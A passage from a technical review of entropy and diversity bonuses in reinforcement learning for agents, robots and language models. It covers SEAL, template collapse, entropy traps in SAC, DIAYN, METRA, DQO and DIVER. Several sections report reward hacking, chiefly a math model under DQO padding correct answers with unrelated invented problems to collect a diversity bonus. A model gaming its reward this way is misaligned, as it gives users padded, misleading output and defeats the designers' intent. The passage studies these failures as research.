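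As the likely, valid attempts lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. The attempts become more varied and their gradients interfere less, so training can again favour the correct ones. As the correct attempts gain probability, the attempts become more alike, and the conditions for the next eruption return. The Echo Trap also begins with attempts becoming more alike, but the agent then keeps repeating itself.

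The measurements support parts of this account. The probability of valid and correct attempts fell during training, and failed attempts interfered more strongly with the rest just before an eruption than just after it. The paper doesn't include an experiment that isolates the cause by changing only the similarity between attempts.

The eruptions did not produce useful exploration. During them, the agents repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that did not appear on the web page. If an attempt with these faults still earned a reward, training reinforced the faults along with the successful actions, and the faults often persisted after entropy fell. In one run, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters never recovered from an eruption, and its reward dropped to zero.

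The remedy, SEAL, adds a small classifier and uses no entropy term. The classifier learns to predict from the model's internal representation of each token whether the token belongs to a successful attempt. Training the model together with the classifier pushes apart the representations of tokens from successful and failed attempts.

| GRPO, success rate | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
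|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 82.6% | 89.3% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.2% | 94.4% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 91.1% | 95.7% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0% | 83.8% | 77.0% | 80.1% |

SEAL also improved the average success rate in all eight comparisons with GIGPO, by between 1 and 9 points. Steadier entropy therefore accompanied better results, although no term in the objective rewarded higher entropy. Li, Im and Li did not test an entropy bonus against SEAL, but their account suggests that one would be unhelpful during an eruption, because it would push entropy up when it was already rising.

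SEAL's classifier gives every token the label of its whole attempt. If an agent chooses the right tool but then makes a mistake, the classifier still labels the tool's name as part of a failure. An outcome reward is coarse in the same way, so a selector gets too little credit for its good choices.

### Varied text that ignores the task

Steady entropy does not rule out the template collapse that Wang and colleagues found, in which reasoning varies but hardly depends on the task. Suppose an agent has four stock explanations and receives one of two equally common puzzles. A responsive agent uses two of the explanations for one puzzle and the other two for the other. A templated agent picks one of the four at random, whichever puzzle it receives.

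| Agent | Total entropy | Entropy for one puzzle | Mutual information | Puzzles identified from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Templated | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |

The templated agent has twice the entropy on each puzzle, but its text contains no information about which puzzle it is solving.

The last column is also a practical test. For each piece of reasoning, the training software calculates how probable it would be after each prompt in the batch, then checks whether the original prompt makes it most probable. If the reasoning ignores its input, the original prompt ranks first no more often than chance, which is 1.6 percent with 64 prompts. The test reuses the model and the attempts from training, so it needs no outside judge.

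In training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Wang and colleagues also found that the reasoning became shorter in all eight environments where they tracked its length, and they interpret this as a drift towards reusable formulas. Shorter reasoning alone wouldn't show such a drift, since a model that has learned a task may need fewer words.

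Across runs, changing the coefficient of either the entropy bonus or the KL penalty altered the entropy much more than the mutual information and rarely led to clearly better performance. Too strong an entropy bonus made training unstable, and performance collapsed. A stronger KL penalty mostly kept the policy close to its starting point.

The correlations with final performance mentioned earlier, positive for mutual information and weakly negative for entropy, come partly from these runs. They also draw on runs with different strengths of a filtering method that raised both mutual information and performance. Some of the positive correlation may therefore reflect the filter's effect rather than a general link between mutual information and performance.

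### When the regulariser takes over

Wang and colleagues support their explanation for template collapse, a lack of reward variation, with a bound. The task gradient g for a prompt x can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time, but 0.1 for one it solves 99 percent of the time. The entropy and KL terms don't shrink with it. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the gradient from these terms was about the same size in every group, while the task gradient grew with the variance.

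As the model solves more of its training problems, the task gradient makes up a smaller share of the update, so a fixed entropy coefficient can become too strong. This might explain why Shen's plain bonus stopped controlling the entropy only after many steps, though Shen didn't measure the task and entropy gradients separately.

The formula uses advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, small accidental differences in reward can still produce large task gradients, so a prompt with nearly equal rewards may add noise to training instead of letting the regulariser dominate the update. The account also fits an entropy bonus better than a KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards variety whatever the prompt, but the reference model's text depends on the prompt, so a KL penalty towards that model needn't make the policy's output independent of the prompt.

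The proposed solution skips uninformative prompts. At each step, the software ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent. Suppose a batch has eight prompts with 16 attempts each. The model solves two of them half the time, one a quarter of the time and one only once. It always solves another two and never solves the last two. With a 90 percent threshold, the filter keeps the first three.

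With PPO, filtering raised the peak success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 percent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent on FrozenLake, a navigation task on slippery ice. It made little or no difference on two math tasks. With GRPO, filtering raised success on Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 percent but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9 to 67.9 percent. Filtering also cut the time per training step on Sokoban by 26 to 41 percent, because fewer attempts entered the update.

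In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained separate models on each quarter. Both performance and mutual information fell steadily from the quarter with the highest variance to the one with the lowest. But the variance is a useful guide only if it comes from the agent's own choices. On FrozenLake, the filter's advantage disappeared when the ice made 80 percent or more of the moves random.

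If a selector has committed too early, the filter may remove the wrong prompts. In the example above, it drops the prompt with one success in 16 attempts, even though that success might be the only evidence that a rarely chosen skill works.

### Tasks where only one action works

An entropy bonus can also lead an agent to choose the wrong action even if the reward is right and training works perfectly. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* with a task in which the agent first goes left or right, then picks a number between −1 and 1. On the left, the reward is 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. On the right, the reward is −1 for every number.

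The best policy goes left and picks a number near zero. But an agent that maximises reward plus entropy also counts the randomness available after each choice. With an entropy coefficient of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the two directions are worth

$$\text{left: } 0.99 \log(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}) \approx -0.60, \qquad \text{right: } 0.99 \log(2\,e^{-1}) \approx -0.30$$

The agent prefers to go right, where it always loses but can act completely at random. In the experiment, soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that maximises reward plus entropy, learned to make this mistake, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned the correct choice.

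The same thing could happen with tools. Suppose that writing a result earns a reward of 0.8 but requires one exact call, while a status check earns nothing but works with any of 50 comments attached. At a temperature of 0.3, varying the comment would add an entropy bonus of up to 0.3 × log 50 = 1.17, so the agent would prefer the status check even though the reward correctly gives it no value. At a temperature of 0.1, the bonus would be at most 0.39, and the agent would prefer to write the result. These numbers are invented, but they show how an entropy bonus can create a preference for a trivial action instead of weakening one.

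Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. They insert a new state between a decision and each of its outcomes. Some actions in the new state lead on to the original outcome, while the others end the episode. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of these two groups of actions, |A₁| and |A₂| are the widths of their ranges and α is the entropy coefficient, the new state has the value

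$$V = \alpha \log\left(|A_1|\, e^{Q_1/\alpha} + |A_2|\, e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right)$$

Adjusting the widths and the reward for ending the episode can give each new state any value. This can make any policy, even the worst one, optimal under the entropy-regularised objective without changing the best policy under the ordinary reward. The proof doesn't show how common such traps are. Each trap is also designed for a given entropy coefficient, so a designer could escape it by choosing a smaller coefficient.

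The status check example also requires a method that gives an early choice credit for the randomness it allows later, as SAC does. AEnt only adds up the entropy at points the model's attempts have already reached, so its bonus doesn't directly reward a choice for leading to easier or more varied text. The example would therefore apply to an agent trained like SAC, but not in the same way to one trained with AEnt.

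Experiments with simulated machines suggest that the problem occurs outside constructed examples. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor model but always failed with realistic control of all four rotors, while PPO succeeded. At one critical moment in the vehicle task, SAC steered further off the path because the states there still allowed many different actions. A value estimate that left out entropy, trained on the same data, favoured a small range of actions that would have brought the vehicle back.

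But SAC outperformed PPO at three other tasks: hopping, balancing a two-part arm and getting around a wall. Although randomness can ruin a precise manoeuvre, it can also help an agent get past a poor solution. In the wall task, PPO kept moving straight towards the goal and never found the way around.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two value estimates together, one with entropy and one without. Where the two differed greatly on the available actions, the agent followed the estimate without entropy. The table gives average rewards with standard deviations. Rewards in the first two columns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

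| SAC version | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient of 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| One coefficient, tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Entropy ignored where it misleads | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Ignoring entropy in selected states roughly halved the losses on the quadrotor task and probably helped on the vehicle task, though results on the latter varied a great deal between runs. On Hopper, where entropy had been useful, the average result fell by about 6 percent and the spread tripled. Tuning one coefficient for the whole task was less reliable and made results worse on both the quadrotor task and Hopper. The selective method isn't meant for practical use, because comparing the two estimates properly requires a broad view of the possible actions in each state, which is unrealistic in large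 problems.

### Entropy of words and entropy of skills

None of these experiments applied an entropy bonus specifically to the choice among named skills. Shen tested tokens in mathematical reasoning. Xu and colleagues and Li, Im and Li trained agents that choose actions, but measured entropy over all the text the agents wrote. Wang and colleagues excluded action tokens from their measure, and Zhang and colleagues studied motor commands. The maze experiments, where random moves repaired options that had stopped learning, come closer, but they added randomness to the moves within each option.

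An entropy bonus on all tokens gives the model little incentive to vary its choice of skill. In the audit of instruction files described earlier, about one token in 700 named a file. If the selector went from complete certainty to choosing evenly among 16 files, the entropy at that token would rise by log 16, or 2.77, but the average over 700 tokens would rise by only 0.004. The model could get the same bonus by varying its wording slightly everywhere else, and the selector's collapse would barely show on a chart of average entropy.

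A designer could instead calculate the entropy over the list of skills and give it a separate coefficient. AEnt's adjustable coefficient would be easy to use for this, but the designer would have to decide which entropy to keep in range. A lower limit on the entropy in each situation would force a selector to make some wrong choices even after it had learned which skill fits. A lower limit on the entropy of its choices pooled across all situations would let it choose the right skill every time, as long as different situations need different skills, but a selector that chose at random would also meet that limit.

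## Bonuses for making skills differ from one another

An entropy bonus on the choice of skill is useful only if the skills differ. When an agent learns its own skills, several may be near copies, and a selector that chooses evenly among ten copies behaves as if it had a single skill. A diversity bonus addresses this by rewarding the agent for learning skills that differ from one another.

### Rewarding skills that a classifier can tell apart

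Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without any task reward. In their method, DIAYN, the software picks a skill z at random at the start of each episode, and the policy follows it until the end. A classifier looks at each state the robot reaches and guesses which skill is running. At every step, the skill earns

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

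where p(z) is the probability of picking the skill in the first place and q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives it after seeing the state s. The reward is zero if the state tells the classifier nothing, and it rises as the classifier becomes surer of the right skill.

With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the classifier is 99 percent sure, the reward is log 0.99 − log 0.1, or about 2.29 per step, close to the maximum of log 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten skills could earn this by running, jumping and flipping in different ways, or by lying still in ten slightly different positions, because the formula doesn't measure how large the differences are. A designer who wants useful behaviour is therefore using a proxy reward that doesn't distinguish the trivial action of lying still from running.

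Even the constant −log p(z) affects what the agent learns. Without it, the reward at 99 percent confidence would be about −0.01 per step, so the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible, which the one-legged Hopper could do by falling over.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills aren't necessarily meaningfully diverse, so they add an entropy bonus on the actions within each skill. A skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others, or its random moves will take it into states where the classifier can't tell them apart. In their experiments, HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, but none of its skills scored above 1,000 on its usual running task, which is roughly what an untrained skill gets for surviving without doing anything.

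The skills were still useful as building blocks. A selector trained on a task reward learned to take HalfCheetah over hurdles and Ant through a series of waypoints, and it outperformed several methods without skills. It did even better on the waypoint task when the designers gave the classifier only the position of Ant's centre of mass, so that skills were rewarded for differing in location rather than posture.

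### When the distribution over skills is learned

DIAYN's selector can't collapse while it learns the skills, because p(z) stays uniform. An earlier method, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), can also learn how often to pick each option. It rewards an option for ending in a state that identifies it, and picks options more often if they earn a high reward.

Learning these probabilities can increase the mutual information between the option and the final state. In an example from the paper, one option always leads to one state, while two others both lead to a second state. If the agent picks all three equally often, the mutual information is 0.64. If it picks the first option half the time and divides the other half between the two duplicates, the mutual information rises to log 2, or 0.69, the same as for two options that lead to different states.

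But a skill that the classifier can't recognise yet looks just like a permanent duplicate. The agent picks it less often, so it gets less practice and falls further behind. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect. To measure it, they added learned probabilities to their own method, with each skill's probability proportional to

$$e^{\ell(z)}, \qquad \ell(z) = \text{the average of } \log q(z \mid s) \text{ over the states the skill visits}$$

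If the classifier gives a practised skill a probability of 0.9 and a new one 0.1, the agent becomes nine times as likely to pick the practised skill. With 50 skills at the start, the effective number of skills (e raised to the entropy of p(z)) fell by a factor of about ten. So selection can collapse to a few skills even when the agent is rewarded only for making skills differ from one another.

The experiment isolates the effect of learning the probabilities, but it doesn't reproduce VIC exactly, because VIC evaluates only the final state and updates the probabilities differently. The version with learned probabilities, which had the smaller set of skills, also did worse than the one with fixed probabilities in 600 tests of imitating a given movement. The movements came from another run of DIAYN, so the test favoured methods that produce DIAYN-like skills.

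*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that a fixed distribution over options ignores the state and never improves with reward, so the agent doesn't learn to combine its options sensibly. DIAYN leaves that to a selector trained later on a task reward, and that selector can still collapse.

### Rewarding distance

The classifier's reward can also discourage a skill from exploring. Gregor and colleagues noticed that the classifier often guesses wrong in a new state, so the agent gets little reward there and tends to stay in states it already knows. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that DIAYN taught Ant only to hold different poses in place. They tested a version with a continuous range of skills, while the earlier experiment in which Ant walked and jumped used a set of separate skills.

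Their own method, LSD, rewards distance instead. It learns a function φ that maps each state to a point in a smaller space, and it treats each skill z as a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$r = \big(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

which is the distance moved in the direction z. Without a further condition, training could raise this reward simply by stretching the map. LSD therefore requires that two points on the map are never further apart than the original states.

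Euclidean distance between states is a poor measure for camera images, because a small change in lighting can alter more pixels than a step forward. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures distance by the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. A single step can then move the point that represents the state on the learned map by at most 1.

A hypothetical episode of 200 steps, with ten skills and directions of length 1, illustrates the difference from DIAYN. One skill moves to a resting position three steps from the start, and the classifier recognises it when the robot arrives. Another runs steadily away from the start, and the classifier recognises it after ten steps. Once recognised, both skills earn a DIAYN reward of 2.29 per step.

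| Skill | Total DIAYN reward | Largest possible METRA reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rest in a distinctive position | 452 | 3 |
| Run away from the start | 436 | 200 |

DIAYN's reward slightly favours resting because a resting robot becomes recognisable sooner. METRA's reward counts only the net distance between the first and last states, so neither resting nor pacing back and forth increases the reward. The quality score in *Learning to Present* had the same property.

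METRA covered the most ground in most of the five simulated environments tested. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images alone. LSD moved robots when it could read their joint positions and speeds directly, but failed with images. A selector trained on top of METRA's fixed skills also achieved the best or nearly the best results on five tasks, so the extra distance was useful for more than the coverage score.

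This advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) left LSD and METRA out of its experiments on a different benchmark because earlier results there had shown no improvement over a newer method. Distance from the start is a good sign that a skill is useful for a robot that has to travel, but less so for an arm that has to reach a nearby object. A skill can also cover distance by changing things it should leave alone. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) aims instead for skills that control particular parts of the state with few side effects elsewhere.

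### A diversity bonus alongside the task reward

DIAYN and METRA learn skills before the agent has a task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* adds diversity to option-critic, where the options and the selector learn together from the task reward. With B(s) as a measure of how differently two options act in state s, the reward becomes

$$R' = (1-\tau)\,R + \tau\,B(s)$$

where R is the task reward and τ sets the weight of the bonus.

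An ordinary entropy bonus would make each option's actions more random, but two identical options that act at random would earn the full bonus. B compares the options with each other, and the paper's notation suggests that it is the cross-entropy of their action probabilities. Under that reading, with two possible moves, an option that goes left 90 percent of the time and one that goes right 90 percent of the time would earn 2.08, while two that both go left 90 percent of the time would earn 0.33. Two identical options that move at random would earn 0.69, so B still partly rewards randomness.

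It also uses actions, which DIAYN deliberately leaves out. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a difference in actions may have no effect, as when a robot grips a cup harder without moving it. An option could get the bonus for such a difference, but here the task reward also encourages it to do something useful.

The second change concerns when options end. Option-critic's rule tends to leave all but the best option untrained, so the new one ignores value and maximises the average of β(s, o) D(s), where β is the probability of ending and D is the standardised bonus:

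$$D(s) = \frac{B(s) - \mathrm{mean}(B)}{\mathrm{std}(B)}$$

If B averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a state with B = 2.0 has D = +2, and training makes options more likely to end there. A state with B = 0.5 has D = −1, and training makes options more likely to continue. Since D averages zero over the sampled states, the rule does not generally push options to end at every step. It also makes options tend to end where the choice of the next one matters, because switching between options that act alike changes little. However, it does not directly encourage the agent to abandon an option that has started to fail.

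In the Four Rooms maze, agents with the two changes learned about as fast as ordinary option-critic. After the goal moved, they recovered faster, by almost 70 steps. On simulated robots, ordinary option-critic soon stopped improving and used mainly one of its two options. With the changes, the agent kept using both and ended with higher rewards than either ordinary option-critic or PPO without options. It learned more slowly at first, which the paper attributes to training two options instead of one.

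The bonus had already improved results on the robots with the old rule for ending options. But the new method is partly designed to produce balanced use, so balanced use isn't separate evidence that both options are useful. Liu and Jing's maze experiments showed that extra options can help simply by making up for poor exploration in each one, and the robot results don't rule out that explanation.

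### Too little difference and too much

A diversity bonus also needs the right strength. Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018), in *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*, studied a method that infers options from an expert's recorded behaviour. In a four-room maze, the options mostly ran for only one or two steps, and an agent learned faster without them. Many options were also very similar, so the researchers added a term, weighted by λ, that rewards the KL divergence between every pair of options.

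| Weight λ | Error | Median option length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.368 | 1.18 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.378 | 1 step |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 4.1 steps |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 6 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.85 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 step |

Deshpande and colleagues offer different explanations for small and large weights. The options may all be copies of one another when the weight is small. With a large weight, they may be too unlike the expert to be useful, so the selector chooses single actions instead. The table doesn't test these explanations, because the median length is one step in both cases.

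An excessive weight is especially harmful with this bonus because it is a KL divergence, which has no upper limit. DIAYN's reward with ten skills, by comparison, can never exceed 2.30. If one option goes left 99 percent of the time and another goes right 99 percent of the time, the divergence between them is 4.5. At 99.9 percent it is 6.9, although the options behave almost the same as before. A large weight therefore keeps pushing options apart long after they are different enough to be useful.

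The longest options also came with the highest error. The error at λ = 0.5 was about 20 percent higher than at 0.001, although the paper says that the term prevents collapse without reducing performance. Among the settings in the table, the agent performed best with almost no bonus. In two Atari games, the researchers allowed 10 and 20 options but found at most three per game that looked useful.

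### Having varied skills and using them

A varied set of skills helps only if the selector finds the right one. Cho and colleagues give a theoretical reason why variety should make this easier. Let δ be the smallest distance between any two skills, measured by how little the states they visit overlap, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. Let ε be the distance between the desired behaviour and the closest skill. If Δ = δ − 2ε is positive, a selector that picks the closest match is right with probability at least 1 − η after seeing

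$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\left(S \log 2 + \log H - \log \eta\right)$$

examples of the desired behaviour, where S is the number of states and H is the length of an episode. With 100 states, 100 steps and a 5 percent chance of error, this comes to about 615 examples for Δ = 0.5 and 15,400 for Δ = 0.1. Greater variety raises δ and so reduces the number needed.

But the result depends on having a skill close to the desired behaviour. Ten resting positions that share no states have δ = 1, the highest possible variety. If the task is to run, ε is also about 1, so Δ is about −1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the selector is given examples of the right behaviour, while a selector trained by reinforcement learning has only the rewards from its own attempts.

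AMPED, a method from Cho and colleagues, first trains 16 skills with two bonuses, one for exploring new states and one for differing from the other skills. On two of the three simulated robots, the bonuses pushed the policy in opposing directions in more than 99.9 percent of samples, so AMPED removes the conflicting part of one gradient before each update. Dropping the diversity bonus lowered total returns by 2 to 17 percent, depending on the robot, which suggests that the variety helped.

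A selector then learns from the task reward which skill to use in each state. It chooses some skills at random during training, less often as training goes on, and always picks the skill it rates highest at evaluation. AMPED's main comparison with other methods doesn't test this selector, because every method in it switched to a random skill every 50 steps. In a separate test, the selector raised total returns by 7 percent on the four-legged robot and 5 percent on the arm, and lowered them slightly on the two-legged Walker.

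For four of the tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned each skill on its own. The table compares the average returns and shows how many different skills the selector still used near the end of training.

| Task | Trained selector | Random skills | Average single skill | Best single skill | Skills used by the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, flip | 674 | 686 | 719 | 913 | 4.0 |
| Walker, run | 467 | 517 | 503 | 603 | 3.7 |
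| Quadruped, stand | 906 | 816 | 911 | 959 | 2.7 |
| Quadruped, walk | 890 | 816 | 837 | 912 | 4.3 |

The selector ended up using only about three or four of the 16 skills. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a stable match between situations and skills, but they also attribute the selector's poor choices to unstable value estimates. On Walker, the selector settled on about four skills and still did worse on average than random switching, though results varied widely between runs.

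Using the right single skill throughout gave the best result on every task, so narrowing to a few skills isn't in itself the problem. But the comparison favours the single skill, because finding the best one meant fine-tuning every skill, each with the full training budget, while the selector had to divide one budget among several. The counts also don't show whether the few skills the selector used most included the best one. The selector may have dropped that skill too early, or kept it but trained it too little.

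## Rewards for varied outputs

A diversity bonus for a language model usually compares attempts at the same prompt, which GRPO already generates. Inverse probability scaling counts identical outcomes, which are rare among long answers. Other methods measure how similar the answers are and reward those that differ from the others. A diversity bonus can stop a model from giving the same kind of answer every time, but the model can also earn it with text that contributes nothing.

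### Measuring how far attempts stand apart

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, call their method DQO. An embedding model turns each attempt into a vector of length 1, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For k attempts with vectors e₁ to e_k, the simplest measure of diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

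$$D = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

DQO uses a determinant instead. If L is the k × k matrix of cosines, det(L) is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Two identical attempts flatten the box, so its volume is zero however far away the other attempts are. DQO uses log det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix, because log det(L) would then be minus infinity and break training. The table compares the two measures for invented groups of three attempts.

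| Three attempts | Average distance | det(L + I) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 0 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Two copies and one unrelated answer | 0.67 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Three different answers, each pair with a cosine of 0.4 | 0.60 | 7.17 | 1.97 |

The average distance favours the group with two copies, because one distant answer makes up for the duplicate. The determinant favours three different answers.

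The same difference appeared when Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit, then sampled each model 100 times. With GRPO alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With the average distance as a bonus, 85 of the 100 answers were New Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, though 45 of the answers were Budapest. The effective number of cities, defined as the exponential of the entropy, was 1.1 with GRPO alone, 3.0 with the average distance and 4.6 with the determinant.

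To give each attempt its own credit, DQO compares the determinant with and without that attempt:

$$b_i = \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

In the table's second group, the unrelated answer gets log(6/3) = 0.69 and each copy gets log(6/4) = 0.41. Because the vectors have length 1, an attempt can get at most log 2, or 0.69, in a group of any size.

The weight of the identity matrix therefore controls how heavily duplicates count. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the credit of each copy from 0.41 to −1.66, while the unrelated answer still gets 0.10. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, this change increased variety but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

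### Padding after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model for math on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When they combined the diversity bonus with a reward for the correct final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

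They tried multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that only relevant text would count. The model then added text that merely looked relevant. For example, after correctly calculating how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Padding a correct answer is a safe way to earn more reward, because the answer stays right and the extra text can only make the response more unusual. When every attempt at a question is correct, GRPO's normalisation probably adds to the incentive by inflating the diversity bonus, as it does with a gated bonus for tool calls.

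The hack did not appear when the reward came from a reward model, a separate network that scores the entire response, because irrelevant text could then lower the score. But a reward model is also a proxy, and the team lists needing one as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks are scored only on the final answer.

The table shows results on GSM8K with the reward model. The last column gives pass@10, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts. α is the weight on the diversity bonus.

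| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| DQO, α = 1 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, α = 5 | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| GRPO with an entropy term | 77.0% | 92.6% |

DQO solved more problems over ten attempts without losing much accuracy on a single attempt. At its standard weight, however, it did slightly worse than the entropy term on both measures. On Dolly, DQO raised the average score from 5.65 to 5.92, while the entropy term lowered it to 4.71. The Dolly scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they are weaker evidence than correct answers to math problems.

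### Paying only for correct answers

DIVER, the method of Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, gates the bonus. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d is the attempt's diversity, the reward is

$$r' = r + \lambda\, d \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]$$

DIVER measures d in two ways. Textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU over the other attempts, where BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences. Equational diversity is the share of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt. DIVER also caps the bonus and gradually lowers λ during training.

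To test the gate, Hu and colleagues compared diversity bonuses for correct answers, wrong answers and all answers. Rewarding diversity in wrong answers or in all answers made responses far longer and severely reduced accuracy. Adding a length penalty to the bonus for all answers limited this growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers avoided both problems.

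Without the gate, when all eight attempts at a question are wrong, GRPO trains only on their differences in diversity. A length penalty removes one easy way to make the attempts differ, but the model can still produce eight short, varied wrong answers.

The paper also presents the bonus as potential-based shaping and states that the best policy stays the same for any fixed λ. This guarantee fails because the shaping terms add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which varies from answer to answer. Two correct answers that used to earn the same reward now earn different totals. With a large enough λ and no gate, a varied wrong answer earns more than an ordinary correct one. The guarantee would hold if the potential had the same value at the end of every answer, but then the bonus could not favour varied answers.

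The gated bonus produced modest gains. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six math tests and three tests in other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| GRPO with looser limits on updates | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| A method that slows the loss of entropy | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, equational diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
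| DIVER, both measures | 43.1 | 58.8 |

DIVER's lead was larger over many attempts. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 50 percent of AIME 2025, 6.7 points more than the entropy method. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 86.7 percent of AIME 2024, 6.7 points more than the next best method. Each of these leads is two problems out of 30. On OlympiadBench, a larger set, DIVER led GRPO by 2.1 points at 32 attempts.

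### Why DIVER may have escaped padding

The gate alone can't explain why DIVER avoided the padding that spoiled DQO's first runs. Those padded answers were correct, so they would have passed the gate and earned the bonus.

Padding can also raise DIVER's measures of diversity. Suppose all four formulas in a solution appear in other attempts, so its equational diversity is 0. Adding an unrelated problem with 12 new formulas raises its equational diversity to 12/16, or 0.75. Unrelated text would raise textual diversity too, because it shares few word sequences with the other attempts.

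The difficulty of the questions may matter more. When every attempt at a question is correct, GRPO trains only on the diversity bonus, and this happens more often with easy problems and small groups. DQO made four attempts at each grade-school problem, while DIVER made eight at each problem from a harder collection. If all questions in a set were equally difficult, four attempts with a 77 percent success rate would all be correct 35 percent of the time. Eight attempts at 43 percent, DIVER's average on its mathematical tests, would all be correct 0.1 percent of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so DIVER's share of all-correct groups must have been much higher than 0.1 percent, but it was probably still smaller than DQO's.

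The cap on the bonus could also help, because once several correct attempts reach it, further padding adds no reward. Lowering λ weakens the bonus only when some attempts are correct and others are wrong, because GRPO's normalisation cancels λ when all attempts are correct.

Model size is a less likely explanation, because DIVER also improved on GRPO with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that padded its answers under DQO.

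A test that counts only correct final answers could miss padding entirely, but DIVER did well in a broader comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, another language model, ranked the responses by completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and placed DIVER's first in 76.4 percent of cases. Answers full of unrelated problems should have done badly on relevance and efficiency, so the result suggests that DIVER avoided large-scale padding. It doesn't show which of DIVER's features prevented it. Running DIVER on GSM8K with and without the cap would help show whether the cap did.

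### Checking the reasoning as well

A stricter gate could also check the text around the final answer. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite worked solutions to math problems so that another copy of the model could learn from them. A rewrite earned a diversity bonus only if its final answer was correct and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated its reasoning as sound.

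An attempt's bonus is the amount by which it raises the average distance between the valid rewrites, or zero if it lowers that average. With two copies and one unrelated answer, only the unrelated answer earns a bonus. Three answers that are equally far apart earn nothing, because removing any one leaves the average unchanged. The bonus therefore rewards an outlier more than it rewards a group of answers that all differ from one another.

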